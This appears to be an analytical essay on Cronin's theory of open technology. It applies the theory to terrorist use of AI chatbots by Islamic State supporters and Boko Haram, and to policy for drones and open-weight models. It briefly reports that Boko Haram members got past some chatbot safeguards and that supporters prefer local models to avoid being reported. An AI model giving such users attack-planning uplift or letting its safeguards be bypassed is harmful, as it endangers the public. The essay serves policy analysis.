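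In June 2025 Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, told readers of its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty. The branch soon withdrew that claim but left the rest of the article in circulation. The magazine's advice was mostly naive and included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Supporters had already been experimenting with AI for about two years, and Broekaert and Clarke think the group usually innovates this way, with official encouragement following supporters' experiments.

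This sequence fits Cronin's account of open technology, in which ordinary users find new purposes for a product before any institution tells them to, though the purposes here were seldom very new. Islamic State supporters used AI to make images, chants, news bulletins and translations, all of which the group had been producing for years. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the group a larger audience or more recruits.

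Evidence of attack planning is thinner. Some supporters discussed asking chatbots for help with explosives, cyberattacks and drone software, but Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether anyone had succeeded. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old supporter suspected of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found no imminent plot, but they did find ChatGPT conversations containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The case is evidence of intent, and it also shows that chatbot conversations can leave police a useful record.

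By April 2026, some supporters on the Rocket.Chat server were recommending locally run models because no company could report their questions to the authorities. Terrorists may therefore choose open-weight models more for their privacy than for their ability. A weaker model is good enough for many small jobs, just as a shop-bought drone was good enough for the Islamic State in Mosul.

Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst possible attacks more severe but adds only moderately to more likely activities, such as propaganda and planning. They also say that small gains in efficiency can accumulate, and that few plots are known partly because outsiders can see so little. Their own method has the same limitation, because someone seriously preparing an attack has good reason not to discuss it in a channel researchers can read.

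### Boko Haram

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, which draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both of the movement's main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactics and security, and to review missions afterwards. One of those factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is an affiliate of Islamic State, whose supporters Broekaert and Clarke studied.

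The interviews suggest much heavier use of AI than the chat channels do. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, quotes Juelich's finding that specialised units and internal training had "institutionalized" the use of AI. Members had also got past some of the chatbots' safeguards. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how leaders gathered their best people and showed them on a projector how the technology worked.

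The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an example of the limits of AI advice. ISWAP wanted its fighters to jump over trenches on motorcycles, as it had seen in a film, and used AI to work out the technique. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. One former fighter told Juelich that trial and error can kill and that AI gives accuracy, but in this case the fighters had AI's help and still learned by trial and error.

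Juelich's study is the strongest evidence that an active group has made AI part of its routine. It is weaker evidence that AI made the group's attacks more successful, because all 27 interviewees were describing past events from memory, and interviews alone can't show which attacks would have failed without AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports Juelich's view that current AI may give terrorist groups only some uplift in planning attacks and solving problems. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what its user could have managed without it.

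The study also gives reason to doubt that AI mainly empowers individuals. Boko Haram could set up training sessions and specialised units because it was already a large armed organisation. The Islamic State's drone programme had the same advantage. A lone supporter can use the same chatbot but has no colleagues to test its advice and correct the mistakes.

CSIS published its brief on 10 July 2026, the same day Juelich's study appeared, so the brief's forecast of modest effects could not take her interviews into account. In December, Daniel Byman, one of the brief's two authors, introduced Juelich's essay for Lawfare and wrote that Boko Haram had used AI to improve its operations and make itself more deadly. The interviews give good support to the claim that AI improved the group's operations, but showing that it made the group more deadly would require comparing its attacks before and after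 it adopted AI.

### The worst cases

Cronin's theory is about popular tools, so it offers little guidance on whether AI could help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons. One successful attack with such weapons could still kill more people than years of ordinary terrorism.

CSIS takes this risk seriously but thinks AI is more likely to remove particular technical obstacles than all of them at once. Terrorists would still need materials, equipment and laboratory experience. It adds that most groups have shown little interest in such weapons, partly because an epidemic could kill their own supporters. It worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals who have no supporters to protect. Some of Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, so an established group may not always be so restrained. The Decoder quotes her judgement that the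 group's use of AI "remains conventional".

### Guns and bombs

The figures still support the specialists who expected terrorists to stay with guns and bombs. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It explains that a new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and that testing one gives the authorities more chances to notice. CSIS therefore expects AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It agrees with critics who say that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculation about worst cases instead of demonstrated use.

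In the 2021 roundtable by Law and colleagues, Cronin expected terrorists to expand their repertoire with technologies such as small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems. She has been right about drones, but the evidence for her prediction about autonomous systems is weaker. Broekaert and Clarke found no clear evidence that the Islamic State had adopted fully autonomous weapons. Analysts have also warned for years that terrorists might use self-driving cars to deliver explosives, but this has not happened.

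The 80 percent figure cannot settle the dispute because it covers only the weapons used in attacks, not the preparation. A bombing planned with a chatbot's help still counts as a bombing. Broekaert and Clarke use Cronin's theory to help explain the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which an Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a crowd. He used several new consumer technologies to prepare for an old method of attack, scouting the area with smart glasses and renting the electric truck through a peer-to-peer service.

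Boko Haram's members also mostly asked AI for help with weapons and tactics they already had. Cronin is right that open technology widens what violent groups can do, but so far AI has helped their planning and propaganda more than it has widened their choice of weapons. The sceptics are right about the weapons, though they may have underestimated how quickly an organised group would adopt AI for everything else.

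Cronin's history also suggests caution about the figures. Terrorists prefer guns and bombs partly because dynamite and the Kalashnikov became widespread, which took time. Narodnaya Volya killed Alexander II fourteen years after Nobel patented dynamite. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so a count of attacks over the last decade includes several years in which no terrorist could have used it.

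## What Cronin says governments and companies should do

Cronin believes governments cannot take back a technology once it is open. Nobel lost control of dynamite, and the US government could not now undo the opening of 1993. Most of her proposals would therefore make societies harder to attack and armed forces quicker to adapt, and few would keep drones or software away from violent groups.

### A middle way

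In her reply to the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Cronin describes the American approach to digital technology as "laissez-faire" and says it carries serious risks. She wants a "middle way" between that approach and authoritarian repression. She cites the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as one consequence of the current approach and predicts more such events if the country does not change it.

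The phrase "middle way" rules out very little, because few people in a democracy would argue for either extreme. Cronin is more specific in her War College article, where she asks for security standards for internet-connected devices, stronger privacy standards, legal rights over personal data and protection against wholesale hacking of databases. She also wants the public to be more resilient to psychological operations online.

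These measures would reduce what an attacker could do with cheap tools, though they would not stop anyone from buying a drone. For example, someone who wants to find a victim with facial recognition software still needs photographs and an address, which a stolen database could provide.

Cronin has since applied the same idea to electricity. In a July 2025 quote on her Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she called the upgrade to energy infrastructure that AI requires a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to replace vulnerable old systems with ones that are easier to defend. This is some of her most practical advice, since the companies will be buying new equipment anyway and the government knows who they are.

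Her 2021 article on counterterrorism for *Survival* makes a similar argument. In the summary on the profile page, she says drifting objectives, public intolerance of risk and a misguided reliance on counterinsurgency led the United States into a worldwide campaign of attrition it could never win. Her title recommends "strongpoint defence", a military term for protecting selected vital places instead of a whole front. That makes sense if too many people have access to lethal technology for a government to pursue them all. But small drones can reach undefended places, and a public that tolerates little risk may not accept leaving those places exposed.

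### Armed forces that adapt

Cronin tells the US military that it cannot "innovate their way out of an open technological revolution" and must instead work with commercial technology and adapt to it. She uses the history of radar to show that using a technology well can matter more than having the best version. Germany entered the Second World War with more advanced radar than Britain, but wasted much of the advantage through rivalry between the services, resistance in the air force and poor doctrine. Britain built its radar into every part of its air defences.

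American submarine commanders had the opposite problem. They had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and rely on sonar, which suited attacks on well-escorted warships. But in the war they had to attack fast convoys of Japanese merchant ships, which they could find only by rising to periscope depth. Cronin cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen, who calculated that sonar directed only 31 of 4,873 known American submarine attacks. The navy removed 30 percent of its submarine commanders for cause in 1942, and younger, more aggressive officers changed the tactics.

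These examples support her claim about adaptation, but they don't show that armed forces need help from civilian tinkerers, because radar and submarines were closed technologies and the navy solved its problem by promoting its own people. Her better argument for that help is that the talent now works outside government. Physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer joined the Manhattan Project partly because it was doing the most advanced research in their field, and the government can no longer offer that in digital technology.

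She therefore wants people with unusual careers to move in and out of military service without penalty. She thinks Army Futures Command, which is responsible for modernising the US Army, will lack the skills to deal with technology companies if its staff are all lifelong officers and officials. She also wants the government to offset some of the financial risk that innovators take. Russia and China force companies to serve military aims, and she opposes doing the same.

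Cronin does not think culture is the main obstacle, despite the 2018 protests by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. She cites a survey from that year in which 53 percent of people under 29 had "great confidence" in the military. That is weak evidence, because a person can trust the military and still refuse to write software for it. She is more convincing when she argues that government contracts are slow, expensive and risky to obtain, and that most start-ups cannot survive the process. That would put off even a founder who wanted the work.

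Her premise about commercial technology has held up. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), private firms increasingly manage, and in some cases dominate, the digital infrastructure that militaries rely on. States encouraged this through selective deregulation and by outsourcing technology development. But an army that follows Cronin's advice becomes more dependent on companies, as Ukraine found with Starlink. She hopes to persuade companies by appealing to their employees' ideals, which leaves a government with few options if a company refuses.

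### A public that is ready before a war

In *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation* (2023), Cronin urges the United States and its democratic allies to prepare their citizens, long before a war begins, to use accessible digital technologies and resist psychological manipulation. Ukraine is her model. Brown reports in the roundtable that Cronin also singles out as exceptions a few Scandinavian and Baltic states on Russia's border, which have built robust systems to protect their digital infrastructure. These countries all had an obvious reason to prepare, and a government further from danger may struggle to persuade people to spend time on it.

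Digital skills, like the technologies, are "multiuse". Cronin describes American militia movements whose members train together, share memes and connect with right-wing groups abroad. A public programme that taught people to build and fly drones would also teach some of these militia members. The benefit probably outweighs this risk, since anyone determined to learn can already do so online.

Resisting manipulation is harder to teach. Spindel asked why some messages inspire global movements while others remain obscure. Cronin answered that malicious people and authoritarian states choose which messages to amplify, often for the chaos the messages might cause rather than for their content. If she is right, teaching people to check claims will solve only part of the problem. Someone also has to deal with the bots and fake accounts that amplify these messages, and platform companies are best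 placed to do it.

### Avant's objections

Avant agrees with Cronin that states should regulate these technologies, but she objects that Cronin has not thought enough about how regulation would affect everyone else or who should regulate.

Her first premise is that the features that make a technology dangerous also make it useful. A rule aimed at cheap, simple and portable technologies could therefore block beneficial uses. It could also push well-meaning people into breaking the law because they no longer think the government's demands are legitimate. Avant's example is Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance.

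Cronin does not answer this point directly in the roundtable, but she had already accepted the premise. In her War College article, she advises the government to encourage tinkerers, which would make little sense if she wanted to restrict their tools. The premise limits how a government can use the lethal empowerment list. The list can help it decide which attacks to prepare for, but using the list to decide what to ban would mean banning many ordinary electronics.

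Avant also thinks that Cronin assumes states will manage violence well. Avant mentions elected leaders who spread falsehoods on social media, targeted killing with drones, and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. Cronin replies that her book is not "a one-sided argument about benevolent state power". She points to its accounts of the Pennsylvania National Guard using a Gatling gun against striking steelworkers in 1892, the Palmer Raids against immigrants in 1919 and the Soviet army's killing of Hungarian insurgents in 1956.

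This answers the charge that she ignores abuses by states, but it doesn't settle the policy question, because past abuse is a reason to limit any new power a government receives. Cronin's proposals on privacy and personal data could provide some of those limits if they applied to the government as well as companies, but she doesn't specify that they should.

Avant also objects that Cronin leaves out bodies that bring companies, civil society and academics together. One is the Global Network Initiative, which tries to limit repressive and violent uses of the internet, whoever is responsible. Avant argues that narrow interests can capture a state, and that governments often act more productively when businesses and civil society groups also make commitments.

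Cronin responds that governing the internet would be the subject of a different book, and that some of the technologies she studies, such as quadcopters that can fly by radio, do not need the internet. She adds that the list of organisations working on robotics and AI is "vast", and names several, including a United Nations centre in The Hague and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her point about quadcopters is fair, but it applies less well to social media, which is central to her account of mobilisation. Naming organisations also does not explain what they should do.

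Avant's last objection is the most damaging. Cronin writes in the book that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agrees, but says that this "is not enough" without an explanation of how regulation could work when the technology changes quickly and, as Cronin admits, policymakers lack technical skill. Cronin's reply is the "middle way", which restates the aim. Her War College article comes closer to an answer with a security standard for connected devices, which a legislature could write and a manufacturer could meet. But she offers nothing as definite for small drones, 3D printers or AI models. Cronin and Major General Patrick Roberson also discussed how governments can, "and sometimes cannot", control dangerous technologies in the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Dynamite to Drones* (2022).

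### Makers that stay connected to their products

Cronin asks companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook to remember that people often use brilliant inventions in ways their inventors did not intend. She also wants them to adopt clear ethical principles and restraints. These are moral appeals, and a company that ignored them would face no penalty.

Spindel's comparison between Nobel and DJI suggests a stronger basis for responsibility. Unlike Nobel, DJI could use its drones' location data to learn something about a misuse and perhaps stop the next one. It seems reasonable to expect more of a maker that can do this. Spindel would extend the discussion to companies such as LG and Samsung, whose household devices also connect to the internet.

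The connection also has drawbacks. The US military stopped using DJI's drones in 2017, and Spindel warns that such technologies can extend the reach of authoritarian governments that collect and store data. She also wonders whether terrorists will start to care where a product was made. Boko Haram's members used both American and Chinese chatbots, so a product's origin apparently did not deter them.

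A company that hosts an AI model has an even closer connection to its users than DJI had. People often tell a chatbot what they are trying to do, while a drone's location may not reveal why someone is flying it. The company can also strengthen the guardrails for every user at once. But to find the few users planning violence, it has to examine the conversations of a great many other users.

Cronin compares customers' dependence on technology companies to serfdom and wants stronger privacy rules, but the same dependence gives a company its best chance of stopping an attacker. A law could let companies investigate suspicious accounts while limiting the data they keep about everyone else. She does not discuss this option in the War College article or her reply to the reviewers.

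Once a model has been downloaded, its developer is back in Nobel's position and has little means of enforcing any conditions in the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The developer's main chance to prevent misuse is therefore before release.

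### Rules for drones and open-weight models

Governments and researchers have recently addressed both problems. A US law now lets state and local police act against drones. Like much of Cronin's advice, it is meant to limit the damage from a technology people will have anyway. Avant's concern about states applies here too, because officers could use the same power against a journalist or protester filming them with a drone. Jamming, a common way to stop drones, may not work on those with anti-jamming software like Twist Robotics'.

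Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for open-weight models, in which a developer has to demonstrate more safety before it gives more access. Most models could remain free to download. If a model crossed a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as with medical data from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

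In Spindel's terms, a sandbox keeps the maker connected to the product. The proposal is also a more specific "middle way" than Cronin's because it specifies who gets access to what. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons.

The hardest part is getting every developer to follow the same rules. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which warned that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the weights of its R1 model. They say R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, but the example shows that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a comparable model.

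They also want more research into safeguards that keep working after a model is released. One approach adds defences that resist tampering, and another, called machine unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Both are at an early stage. Until they work reliably, a tiered system depends on keeping the weights of the most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, and a single approved researcher could defeat it by leaking them.

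The European Union has gone furthest towards common rules. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, recommends core safety measures before release for both open and closed models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers under the AI Act. Those powers give developers a reason to be careful before release, but no regulator can retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

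The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* puts more weight on incentives. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, recommends federal guidelines to clear up legal ambiguities, partnerships between government and business to validate AI systems, and "risk-tiered liability shields", which would protect developers from some lawsuits depending on the level of risk. This answers Avant's question about how to regulate without stifling innovation, because developers could keep working and gain legal protection by being careful. But a shield could leave victims with less compensation, and it would give little incentive to foreign developers whom American courts cannot reach.

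Tiered release has a better chance of working for AI than a similar scheme would have had for dynamite, because only a few organisations can train a leading model from scratch, whereas Nobel's rivals could easily copy his product. But open-weight models are close enough behind the leading ones that holding back one model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. The delay is most useful if governments use it to fix the insecure devices and poorly protected databases on Cronin's list.
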